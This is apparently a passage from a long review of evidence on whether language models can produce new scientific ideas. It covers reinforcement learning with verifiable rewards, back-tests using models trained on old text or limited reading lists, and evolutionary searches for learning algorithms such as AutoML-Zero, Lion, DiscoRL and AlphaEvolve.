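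On this account, pretraining supplies the solutions and the reward selects them. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the Nature version of the R1 paper, is closer to this view than its title might suggest. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation bring it out. However, Yue and colleagues did not test R1-Zero, and they leave open whether much longer training would take a model beyond what its base model can do.

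### Replies from longer and better-directed training

Liu and colleagues trained for longer in a 2025 project called ProRL. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), they reported gains over the base model on tasks where it had done poorly, particularly puzzles with shapes made of letters. *RL Grokking Recipe* also cautions that because the training data were large and mixed, it is hard to distinguish what the model discovered from what it had seen before. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) changes the algorithm to encourage more varied attempts, and reports solutions to problems that the base models never solved, even when sampled many times.

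To achieve these results, training has to get around the zero advantages in GRPO. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that the problems that most require new reasoning have no successful attempts to reinforce, so something outside the reward has to make them learnable. A curriculum does this by ordering the problems so that easier ones prepare the model for harder ones. Detailed rewards are another possibility. According to *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), Sun and colleagues found that models could learn problems they had never solved if the reward was fine-grained enough. The literature of 2023 may therefore have been right about the value of detailed feedback, but for a different stage of the work.

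People disagree partly because they count different things as new. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail at k = 256. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the long problem 35% of the time. By the pass@k measure, it has gained an ability, although it could already do each step some of the time.

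An experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) is consistent with this. The researchers generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them with correct rewards. The trained model did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model, apparently by chaining together single calculations that the original could already do accurately. A Llama model of similar size did not get that far.

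### Gains from meaningless rewards

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported a result that seemed to support the sceptics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement on this test could hardly have come from learning which answers were right.

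The review describes three competing explanations. The first is that the limit on each update tends to reinforce whatever the model already does most, which in this case was a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. The second is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. The third is that strong models improve under random rewards for more general reasons, since the bias in the updates looks too small to explain the gains and some other models improve too.

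Memorisation probably accounts for a good part of the gains, which largely vanished on AIME 2025. On the fresh problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination affected its own experiments, because its training problems do not appear among the listed sources for the Qwen model. This argument covers only the training problems, and a model can also have memorised the test problems.

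A more recent experiment is harder to explain by memory alone. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave models strings of random tokens in place of problems and rewarded the answers at random. The result depended strongly on whether the words "Solve the math problem" came before the random tokens. The instruction apparently brought out mathematical habits, which some of the random updates then reinforced. Such gains show that a model had unused ability. But R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with correct rewards, and the gains from random rewards don't imply that they would have achieved anything similar there.

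### The evidence from 2026

Studies from 2026 mostly support a mixed answer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model answered incorrectly before RL and correctly afterwards. The base model solved 23.5% of them in one random attempt, 91% within 16 attempts and all within 64. After training seemed to have levelled off, the researchers restarted it and continued for 2,000 steps, which raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. They conclude that short training mainly brings out existing ability, and that longer training can add a modest amount.

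Researchers have also looked inside the networks. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changed which outputs the model chose without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), by contrast, identifies 13 internal features connected with reasoning that were nearly inactive early in training and clearly active by the end. It concludes that RL built them from scratch. That may be too strong, because a feature that the base model used only once in ten thousand solutions would also look inactive on average.

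*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) also proves that a model trained with RL can move arbitrarily far from ordinary language while still maximising its reward, whereas training on examples keeps a model near those examples. The theorem shows that such drift is possible but gives little indication of how far a model will drift in practice. Other work suggests that RL tends to find solutions close to the base model when it can. The 2026 paper hypothesises that large drift occurs when a task requires the model to discover new behaviour. If so, drift would be a useful sign of such discovery in future experiments.

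### What this implies for the reach of human text

If Yue and colleagues are right, training on human writing lets a base model solve more problems than its ordinary answers suggest, but the model needs a few hundred attempts and a way to check which one is correct. For a competition problem, the check takes a fraction of a second. A base model might likewise include a good network design among 256 suggestions, but identifying it could take 256 training runs.

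If the gains from RL come from combining familiar steps more reliably, then models learn the steps from text and learn to combine many of them through practice. That would be enough to produce an idea like the Transformer, which combined parts that had already been published, provided the model had some way to check whether it was getting closer. If RL can instead build abilities that the base model lacked, then today's reasoning models can do some things they didn't learn from text.

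Distillation complicates all three readings. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after its own large-scale RL, but 72.6% when it was instead given ordinary next-token training on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model solved more problems than its base at every k they tested. Next-token training on written examples can therefore teach a model reasoning that it would not have found through its own RL. In this case, a larger model had first found much of that reasoning by trial and error.

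## Tests that hide later knowledge from the model

One way to find out what a reader in 2016 could have done is to train a model only on text up to that year. In the forum proposal, researchers would ask this model for 1,000 ideas for better architectures. A second model, trained without this cutoff, would then compare the ideas with what people went on to invent. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has similarly asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Both are back-tests, a term from finance for trying out a trading strategy on past prices.

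Nobody appears to have published a run of the 2016 test, so the available evidence comes from two substitutes. Some researchers have trained fairly small models on much older text. Others have shown current models only papers published before the one whose idea the models must find.

Even a successful run of the 2016 test would be hard to interpret, because a list of 1,000 ideas could contain a match by chance. If each idea had a 1 in 1,000 chance of resembling the Transformer, at least one would do so in 63% of runs. The judging model, which compares the ideas with the Transformer, also makes mistakes. If it wrongly accepted one idea in 500, a list with nothing relevant in it would still produce a match 86% of the time. Researchers would have to compare the same list with designs that failed, to see how easily the judging model finds a resemblance. A real match would show only that the tested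 model had proposed the design, unless it also ranked the idea near the top of the list.

### Models trained on old text

Levine and colleagues call a model trained only on historical text a vintage language model. Their model, talkie-1930, has 13 billion weights and is the largest they know of. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. That is small by current standards; DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero, was trained on about 57 times as many tokens.

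The team wants to know whether such a model can arrive at later inventions. Their examples are Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind the photocopier. The announcement reports no attempt at any of these. Its main result addresses the more modest question of whether a model that has never read about digital computers can learn to program.

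Levine and colleagues tested the vintage models on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, each with tests that a correct solution has to pass. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions into the context window as examples and gave the model 100 attempts at each problem. They did the same with modern models of identical architecture, trained on web pages. The vintage models did far worse, though they improved slowly as training computation increased. All their correct solutions were either single lines, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. It did so by copying the example and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

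Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions, which is plausible, but people had written about ciphers and subtraction long before 1930. The model lacked the notation, and the prompt supplied plenty of it. The result is therefore only weak evidence against Byrnes's prediction that a model could not learn linear algebra from its context window. The model also needed only one success in 100 attempts, and the tests were used to pick it out.

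Another experiment measured how well the model predicted descriptions of later events. The researchers took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and calculated the model's bits per byte for each, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the text's probability divided by its length in bytes. For a 100-byte description, a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per byte makes the text about a million times less likely. Bits per byte increased for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

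Part of the increase in surprise must come from vocabulary, so it is not a clean measure of how far ahead the model can predict. A reader from 1930 would find a sentence about a satellite or a transistor improbable even if that reader could have foreseen the event. The 1930s and 1940s may also look less surprising than they should, because the training data included text about some events from those decades.

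Later knowledge leaked into the model even though the team tried hard to prevent it. This can happen when a library has the wrong date for a book, or when an old text carries a modern introduction or footnotes. The researchers filtered the corpus with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of the model with 7 billion weights still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The larger model has learned some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaks like these are easy to spot because nobody would think the model had worked out such events itself. A leaked sentence about a scientific idea would be much harder to tell from an original thought.

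Old text is also poor training material because machines transcribed nearly all of it from paper and made many errors. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems built on language models make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts. Talkie did about as well as its modern twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the knowledge gap.

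The researchers also had to teach talkie to answer questions without teaching it anything modern. They made training examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and guides to letter writing. But they also used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this training, the 7-billion-weight version wrote in the style of an internet list. A back-test would be safer with the base model, which was trained without any modern model.

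The current talkie model is too small for its results to show much. If it failed to invent the helicopter, the reason might be that the model is weak and the books it was trained on were badly transcribed. In April 2026 the team was training a successor at about the level of GPT-3, which they hoped to release that summer. They also estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model as capable as the original ChatGPT.

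Hassabis's test also needs a prompt that doesn't give away the answer, a problem that more text would not solve. By Zahavy's reasoning, mentioning falling observers would give away the hardest step, and even asking for a new theory of gravity would reveal which part of physics to doubt. This is less of a problem for the machine-learning version, because "find a better architecture" was already an obvious request in 2016. Text from that period also needs little transcription. However, leakage of later knowledge into the text would be worse, because people keep editing old web pages and nearly everything now written about language models mentions the Transformer.

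### Current models with an old reading list

Training a strong model from scratch for each test is expensive, so the alternative is to use an existing model and control only what it reads during the test. *Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) did this with 643 recent papers. Of these, 120 were oral presentations at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and the rest came from Nature journals in astronomy, chemistry, materials science, medicine and physics.

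For each paper, the researchers collected the works it cited that had come out before it. They gave a language model the titles and abstracts of these works under neutral labels and asked for five different hypotheses about what the next paper might propose. Other language models then compared each hypothesis with the real title and abstract. A hypothesis matched only if it had the same core idea, so one on the same topic but about a different question did not count.

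Another version added review by models. The four strongest models each wrote five hypotheses. The other models criticised these, and the model that wrote each one could revise it. The hypotheses then went into five small tournaments, one for the first hypothesis from each model, one for the second, and so on. The judges saw only the reading list. The five winners were then compared with the real paper.

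| Field | Papers | Matching hypotheses, seven single models | Matching hypotheses after review and tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 120 | 3.4–8.2% | 22.9% |
| Astronomy | 85 | 5.3–14.7% | 36.5% |
| Chemistry | 105 | 6.6–15.0% | 38.4% |
| Materials science | 117 | 5.9–14.0% | 40.1% |
| Medicine | 78 | 4.8–14.6% | 41.6% |
| Physics | 138 | 6.7–15.0% | 36.4% |

All seven models did worst on machine learning. Its ideas may be harder to anticipate, but a conference's choice of talks and a journal's choice of articles are different samples, which could also affect the comparison between fields.

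### What the match rates mean for five tries

On average across the fields, 13.3% of hypotheses from the best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the paper's idea. The chance that at least one of five hypotheses would match a given paper's depends on how the matches are spread across papers. It would be 13.3% if all five always matched or missed together, 51% (1 − 0.867⁵) if they were independent and the chance were the same for every paper, and about 67% (5 × 13.3%) if no paper ever had more than one match.

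Chen and colleagues also measured this directly. They used the best single model in each field, with a slightly different set of judges:

| | Matching hypotheses | Papers with at least one match in five, if independent | Papers with at least one match, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields, best single model | 14.6% | 55% | 55.1% |
| All fields, review and tournament | 35.6% | 89% | 57.1% |
| Machine learning, best single model | 9.3% | 39% | 38.9% |
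| Machine learning, review and tournament | 22.9% | 73% | 40.1% |

For single models, the measured figures are almost exactly what we would expect if matches were independent. This is probably because two opposing effects happen to cancel out. Some papers are easier than others, which bunches the matches together, but the models had to write five different hypotheses, which spreads the matches out.

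The tournament's figures are far from what independence would predict. That prediction is a little too high, because no judge assessed hypotheses from its own model, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Review and selection multiplied the number of matching hypotheses by about 2.4 but barely increased the number of papers with a match. In machine learning, the share of papers with a match rose from 38.9% to 40.1%. Where a single model had one good guess among five, the tournament tended to return several versions of it.

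Review by models therefore helped a good deal in selecting hypotheses but little in proposing them. Someone who could follow up only one hypothesis in five would clearly be better off with the tournament's. Part of the benefit may come from starting with 20 hypotheses instead of five, and Chen and colleagues have not yet run the comparison that would separate this from the effect of criticism. They did calculate that the result would be 30.8% over all fields if someone who knew the answers picked the best hypothesis in each of the five groups before any revision. This is less than the tournament's 35.6%, which suggests that the revisions brought some hypotheses closer to the real paper.

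The tournaments may also have made the hypotheses easier to match, because longer text contains more details for a judge to recognise. A single model's hypothesis averaged 56 words, while a tournament winner averaged 114.

The tournament's judges were instructed to pick the hypothesis that "better fits the latent research idea implied by that bibliography" and not to prefer novelty for its own sake. This is a sensible way to guess what a group of authors did. But a researcher choosing a network design needs to know which idea will work, and the experiment didn't test this.

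### Leakage in current models

The models in *Reconstruction* had read much of the internet, possibly including some of the papers they were supposed to anticipate. An example that Chen and colleagues use to explain their scoring shows the problem. "How much do language models memorize?" trained models on data with no patterns, so that they could learn only by memorising, and found that models store about 3.6 bits per weight. Given the bibliography, the Chinese model Kimi K3 proposed training Transformers on random tokens and measuring the bits stored per weight. All the judges accepted this as a match.

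Kimi K3's proposal is impressive because it describes the right experiment, although it does not give the answer of 3.6 bits, which took hundreds of training runs to establish. But the paper had been public since May 2025, and Chen and colleagues estimate that Kimi K3's knowledge extends to March 2026, so its training data may have included the paper.

The researchers therefore looked separately at the 236 papers that first became public after 22 March 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff of any model in the study. On these papers, 31.1% of the tournament version's hypotheses matched, averaged over the fields, compared with 39.6% on earlier papers. In machine learning, the figures were 19.7% and 24.3%. The best single model averaged 12.4% on the later papers. The two groups contain different papers, so the gap does not measure the effect of leakage, but leakage cannot explain all the matches.

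This is the study's most useful result for the question of text-trained models, with two qualifications. Only 35 of the later papers are in machine learning. Also, the companies behind four of the seven models have not published a training cutoff, so Chen and colleagues assumed one 116 days before each model's release. The latest of these estimates, for Kimi K3, is the date that separates the earlier papers from the later ones. If Kimi's training data ran a few weeks past that date, it could have included some of the later papers.

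Even with a reliable date, this would not be a test of text alone, because all seven models have also been post-trained. The Python experiment with talkie, though simple, is a better test in this respect.

### What the reading list gives away

A paper's bibliography is a biased sample of the literature, because researchers compile it after they have the idea and mostly include work that the idea builds on. A reading list taken from the Transformer paper's bibliography would contain the papers behind most of the Transformer's parts, along with some rival approaches. But a reader in 2016 had to find these papers among thousands of others, with no indication that they belonged together.

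Yang and Bing (2026), in *MOOSE-Star*, offer a way to estimate how much this helps. They treat a hypothesis as a research background combined with a few outside inspirations, each from one earlier paper. For example, backpropagation, the standard method for computing how to adjust a network's weights, combines multilayer networks with the chain rule from calculus. With ten million papers in the world and three inspirations to find, there are about 10²¹ ordered combinations, or about 70 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. A bibliography of 40 papers leaves 64,000 combinations, or 16 bits, so the reading list has supplied about 54 of the 70 bits.

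This exaggerates the real advantage, because no competent researcher treats ten million papers as equally promising. Yang and Bing also exaggerate when they call it mathematically intractable to train a model to go straight from background to hypothesis, since a model does not have to search blindly either. Still, finding the things to combine may be most of the difficulty of a combination, and *Reconstruction* leaves out much of that search.

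Yang and Bing train a model on the two parts separately. It first learns to pick the right inspiration from 15 papers, then to write the next piece of the hypothesis using that inspiration. To search a large literature, they arrange the papers in a tree by similarity, and the model starts with a broad area and narrows it down. If every branching offered 15 choices, six correct choices would be enough to reach any one of ten million papers. If each choice were right 80% of the time, the model would reach the right paper on about one attempt in four. Yang and Bing report that this kind of search keeps improving with more computation, whereas generating whole hypotheses at random stops improving when an idea needs several inspirations.

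Their dataset contains 108,717 papers, mainly in biology, chemistry, medicine and psychology, and they tested on papers from October 2025, after the cutoff of the models they used. They extracted the right inspirations for each paper from its own citations. Their system has to search for these inspirations itself, but its training and scoring still depend on scientists' later accounts of where their ideas came from, which scientists do not always know and sometimes tidy up.

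A third study, *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026), gives the model even more of the answer. A language model read each of about 17,000 papers and named two earlier ones whose ideas that paper combined. Another model then received summaries of these two "parents" and had to predict the main insight of the later paper. One example in the study is AlphaGo, whose parents are a paper on deep neural networks and one on learning by self-play. Anyone given just those two summaries already has most of what they need to come up with AlphaGo, because the hard part was deciding to combine them.

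Even so, the models did not do well. A language model scored each prediction from 1 to 10 for its similarity to the real insight, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of two doctoral students on a sample of 60. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, which on the study's scale means that a prediction has roughly the right topic but misses the main contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same.

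The researchers then trained the small model with RL, using the similarity score as the reward and only language-processing papers from before July 2023. Its scores on later papers rose to about 35% above those of Gemini 3 Pro, and it also improved in fields outside the RL training, such as physics and economics. Next-token training on the correct insights helped only a little. The reward is based on what researchers did next, unlike the verifiable rewards used in mathematics. The model therefore gets better at anticipating researchers but learns nothing directly about which of their ideas were right.

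The test papers came out after the examples used for RL, but not necessarily after Qwen3-4B's original training. The model was released in 2025, when some of the test papers were already old. He-Yueya and colleagues take the date split as evidence against memorisation. The split rules out memorisation during the RL stage, but RL could still have improved the model's use of material from pretraining.

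### Good ideas that do not match

All three studies count an idea as correct if it resembles the one in a particular paper. He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge that this is only one of many ideas that could follow from the same sources. A model that read the translation literature of 2016 and proposed something better than the Transformer would fail the test. Match rates can therefore understate how often models produce worthwhile ideas, even though the reading lists inflate them as a measure of independent discovery.

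Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, avoids this by not requiring a match with any one paper. A system reads papers on the atmospheres of distant planets published through 2020 and writes research questions. Mao then retrieves the papers from 2021 to 2026 that are most similar to each question, and a language model decides whether they answered the question, made progress on it, raised it without resolving it, or ignored it. The model also records whether later work refuted an assumption behind the question.

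In the main experiment, four methods each produced 125 questions. In the first, GPT-4.1 read a sample of abstracts and suggested the most valuable open questions. In the second, a simple program searched for contradictions, such as one abstract that reports water on a planet and another that finds none, and GPT-4.1 turned each contradiction into a question. The third inserted the same contradictions into a fixed sentence, without a language model. In the fourth, each question was whether the main result of a randomly chosen paper would hold up.

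| Source of the questions | Later papers took up the topic | Later papers answered the question | Later papers refuted an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Contradictions, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| Contradictions, fixed wording | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Random papers, fixed wording | 73% | 11% | 0% |

The program without a language model did better than GPT-4.1 alone at producing questions that later research answered. Mao concludes that the useful signal is mainly in the structure of the earlier evidence. The results support a weaker claim, because a difference as large as the one between 25% and 15% would arise by chance about 8% of the time. In a second experiment, with 50 or slightly fewer questions per method at each of four cutoffs, the program beat GPT-4.1 alone only for 2020. For 2010, 2015 and 2024, GPT-4.1 alone had more of its questions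 answered, by 6 to 12 percentage points.

The combination, however, had the highest share of answered questions at all four cutoffs, between 26% and 34%, compared with 10% to 22% for GPT-4.1 alone. The contradictions apparently gave the model specific topics, which it could turn into questions precise enough to answer. Only 5% of the questions that GPT-4.1 wrote alone named a particular planet or other object. A prompt that asked for narrow, testable questions might have reduced the gap.

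The test with the 2024 cutoff also checks for leakage, because GPT-4.1's training data ended in June of that year and Mao judged the questions using only papers from 2025 and 2026. If the model had been recalling later papers in the earlier tests, it should have done worse here. Those papers answered 16% of its questions, about the same share as before. Leakage seems to have mattered little, though perhaps only because the questions were too general for recalling particular papers to help.

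Leakage can also come through people. In *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a companion paper, Mao describes a pilot with ten questions, all of which later papers took up. A 2017 analysis had found surprisingly little water on the planet HD 209458 b, and one question was whether this was a fact about the planet or a product of the method of analysis. By 2025, three independent studies had found that it was the method. This was a real success, but a human reviewer had sorted the contradictions beforehand, finding only one genuine conflict among the 16 examined, and human editors rewrote three of the questions. One of the ten questions was whether observations by the James Webb Space Telescope had confirmed predictions made before its launch. The telescope launched in December 2021, a year after the cutoff, so somebody who knew what came later evidently influenced the wording.

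### Judges that agree with each other

Mao's most important result for the other back-tests is that the classification of questions was far less reliable than agreement between language models suggested. Two human readers independently classified 90 of the questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Two of the most capable language models agreed with each other much better, at 0.60, but none of the five models compared agreed with the professional human annotators at more than 0.26.

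In another check, Mao paired each question with papers retrieved for a different one. The model judge should have found nothing relevant, but it still marked the question as taken up by later research in 20% of cases, compared with 74% when it had the right papers.

Chen and colleagues have so far checked their judges only against each other, and the judges disagree. Claude and GPT consistently scored the tournament's hypotheses higher than the other two judges did, and scores typically varied by about ten percentage points around the average. Deciding whether two abstracts describe the same idea is probably easier than deciding whether a literature has answered a question, so the judges may agree with people more than they did in astronomy. Until somebody measures that agreement, the low scores are particularly uncertain, because if a judge wrongly accepted only 3% of hypotheses, 14% of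 papers would have at least one false match in five tries.

### From ordinary papers to paradigms

The conference judged the 120 machine-learning papers in *Reconstruction* to be among the best of their year, but at most a handful will turn out to be paradigms, and nobody can yet tell which. The average across all 120 is weak evidence about those few. They could be harder to anticipate than the rest, because they drop an assumption that the other papers share, or easier, if many people are already close to them. The Transformer's main idea, attention without recurrence, is simpler to state than the contribution of a typical conference paper.

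Back-tests on known paradigms would be more informative, and the existing studies suggest how to design one for 2016. The model would need to search the literature itself, without the Transformer's bibliography. The researchers would need to count how often its suggestions resembled abandoned designs, and have people check a sample of the matches. They could also ask the model to rank its ideas. A laboratory could have found the Transformer with ten sets of experiments if it came tenth in a list of 1,000, but the list would have been of little practical use if it came five-hundredth.

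Even a well-run test would cover only one case, chosen by people who knew how it ended. Another way to avoid leakage is to record a system's suggestions now and compare them with papers that have not yet been written. In August 2026, Mao published 200 questions from four systems, to be judged against papers from 2027 to 2030. The results of such a test would be harder to interpret in machine learning, because many of the researchers who write the papers of 2030 will have asked similar models for ideas. A suggestion could then match a later paper either because the model predicted the work or because researchers had followed a model's suggestion.

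## Programs that search for learning methods by experiment

The models in the back-tests could suggest ideas, but they could not train a network to test them. Other systems generate candidate learning methods, run each one on a test problem and build new candidates from those that score well. Some of these systems use no human text, while others have a language model suggest the candidates.

### Learning programs built from basic mathematics

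*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the least restricted searches of this kind. The researchers fixed only the outline of each candidate program, which has one part that sets up the memory, one that makes a prediction, and one that learns from the correct answer. The instructions come from a list of 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

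The search starts with a population of empty programs. In each cycle, it picks about ten at random and copies the one with the best score. It usually changes the copy at random, for instance by adding an instruction, deleting one, or altering which number an instruction reads. The copy then replaces the oldest program in the population.

In one experiment, the data came from "teacher" networks with two layers and random weights. When the search used a single teacher, the winning program contained that teacher's weights as constants. With 100 teachers, no fixed constants would work, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation. The researchers had made this program easier to find by allowing only operations that such a network needs.

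They then allowed nearly the whole list and set the programs to tell apart pairs of objects in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. In 13 of 20 searches, the result beat a two-layer network trained in the standard way. On the original images, the best program was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the network. The program added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, rescaled its gradients and combined weights from different moments in training, all techniques that researchers already knew.

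In further experiments, Real and colleagues started from the working network and changed the problem. They ran each version 30 times, along with 30 control runs without the change:

| Change to the problem | What evolution added | Runs with the change | Control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Random noise inside the network | 8 | 0 |
| 10 passes through the data instead of 100 | A learning rate that falls over time | 30 | 3 |
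| Ten kinds of object instead of two | A learning rate calculated from the average weight | 24 | 0 |

The first two additions are standard remedies for these problems. The third is more interesting because the researchers could not say why evolution selected it, which makes it a small example of a search finding something nobody had a reason to propose.

Google Research's public announcement of *AutoML-Zero* compares earlier searches to building a house from prefabricated rooms, and this one to building with bricks and mortar. The drawback of using such small parts is that very few combinations are useful. Even for fitting a straight line to data, only about one random program in ten million did better than the standard method. On other simple tasks, good programs were as rare as one in 10¹², so picking one out from random programs would take about 40 bits of selection.

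The largest searches ran 10,000 processes for five days. At 2,000 programs a second on each processor core, the slower of the speeds that Real and colleagues report, that would be nearly nine trillion programs. Such speeds were possible only because the test problems were tiny. Under the outline, programs processed one example at a time and had no loops, so they could not use important methods such as convolution or batch normalisation, which rescales values across a group of examples. The search was a demonstration, and the field did not adopt the programs it evolved.

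### Searches that begin with a human design

Other searches at Google started from designs that already worked. In 2019 David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le began with the Transformer and evolved new arrangements of known layers, testing them on English–German translation. Their Evolved Transformer, which mixed convolutions with attention, reached a record 29.8 BLEU at a large size, though its advantage over the original was clearer at small sizes. It did not replace the Transformer. AutoML-Zero used a method from this work for dropping weak candidates early, which made its search about five times faster.

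In 2023 a team that included several of the same researchers evolved an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of weights. They started from a version of Adam, the usual choice, and arrived at Lion. For a weight w with gradient g and running average m, Lion calculates

w ← w − η × sign(0.9m + 0.1g), then m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The number η sets the size of the step, and the formula omits a term that keeps weights small. The step depends only on the sign, so a weight with a gradient of 10 moves as far as one with a gradient of 0.001. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average for each weight instead of two. Its inventors reported better results than Adam on several large tasks, and some other teams have used it, but it has not become the standard. People had to simplify the evolved program by hand to get it into this form. Updating by sign and averaging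 gradients were both old ideas, so Lion is a combination in Boden's terms.

### A learning rule that is itself a network

Reinforcement learning offers a harder test because its central ideas took people decades to develop. One is the value function, an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow from a situation s. Another is temporal-difference learning, which corrects this estimate after every step:

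V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose a program expects 5 more points, earns 1 and then expects another 6. Its first estimate should have been about 7, so the temporal-difference rule raises it by a fraction α of the 2-point difference. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could discover alternatives to basic concepts like this one.

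Five years later, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, answered much of that question with DiscoRL, a system whose learning rule is a neural network. A population of game-playing agents acts and makes predictions, and the rule network takes the results as input and sets targets that each agent learns to match. The researchers also train the rule network, by gradient descent, so that agents trained with it earn more reward. They chose the games and decided that agents would learn from targets, but they left the meaning of some predictions open.

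According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule discovered on 57 Atari games scored 13.86 on that benchmark, higher than earlier rules designed by people. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, where 1 usually represents the level of a human player. The rule also worked on games not used in its discovery, including NetHack, and a version discovered on a more varied set of 103 environments did better still. Oh and colleagues found that some of the agents' predictions anticipated large rewards, or how uncertain the agent would be about its next actions.

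DiscoRL is the best evidence so far that a machine can find a leading learning rule from experience alone, without anyone specifying what the agents should predict. But games take little compute to run and are scored automatically, and a rule that works on them may not help with training language models. DiscoRL is not yet a paradigm, because most work in reinforcement learning does not build on it.

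### Language models in place of random changes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to change programs, whereas AutoML-Zero changes them at random. People supply a starting program and a way to score it. The model then repeatedly writes new versions based on earlier attempts and their scores. Google reported that this improved the scheduling of jobs in its data centres and cut the time needed to train its Gemini models by about 1%. Google put these improvements to use, but they only improve the engineering of existing methods.

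AlphaEvolve has also produced a learning method. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, a summary of later work at DeepMind, describes applying the system to games with hidden information, as in poker. The system found what the summary calls a new variant of regret minimisation, an existing family of methods in which a player shifts towards the moves it regrets not having made.

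In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) point out that AlphaEvolve's language model never learns from the search, because its weights stay fixed and only its prompts change. Their system instead uses reinforcement learning to keep training the model on the single problem it is trying to solve. Each run has 50 rounds of 512 attempts and costs about $500.

Ordinary RL raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. The researchers therefore weight an attempt with reward R by

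e^(βR) / average of e^(βR) over the group

and subtract 1. If three attempts earn 1, 2 and 3, ordinary RL with the average as its baseline gives them advantages of −1, 0 and +1. With β = 2, the new formula gives about −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training now discourages the second-best attempt as well. The system also starts many attempts from earlier solutions, and favours those that have led to the best single result.

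| Problem | Best human result | Result after training during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Bound in a mathematical problem of Paul Erdős (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380876 |
| Running time of a program on an A100 chip | 4,531 µs | 2,198 µs |
| Running time on the newer H100 chip | 1,371 µs | 1,161 µs |
| Score in a past programming contest | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Score for removing noise from cell data | 0.64 | 0.71 |

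AlphaEvolve had reached 0.380924 on the Erdős problem. The gains range from a halved running time to about 0.01% in the programming contest. The team used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, whereas the previous best AI results had required closed frontier models. This suggests that changing the weights helps, which fits the emphasis on lasting changes in Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. But 50 rounds on one problem is far less than the years of accumulated learning he has in mind, and none of the problems was to find a learning method.

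### What 1,773 experiments selected

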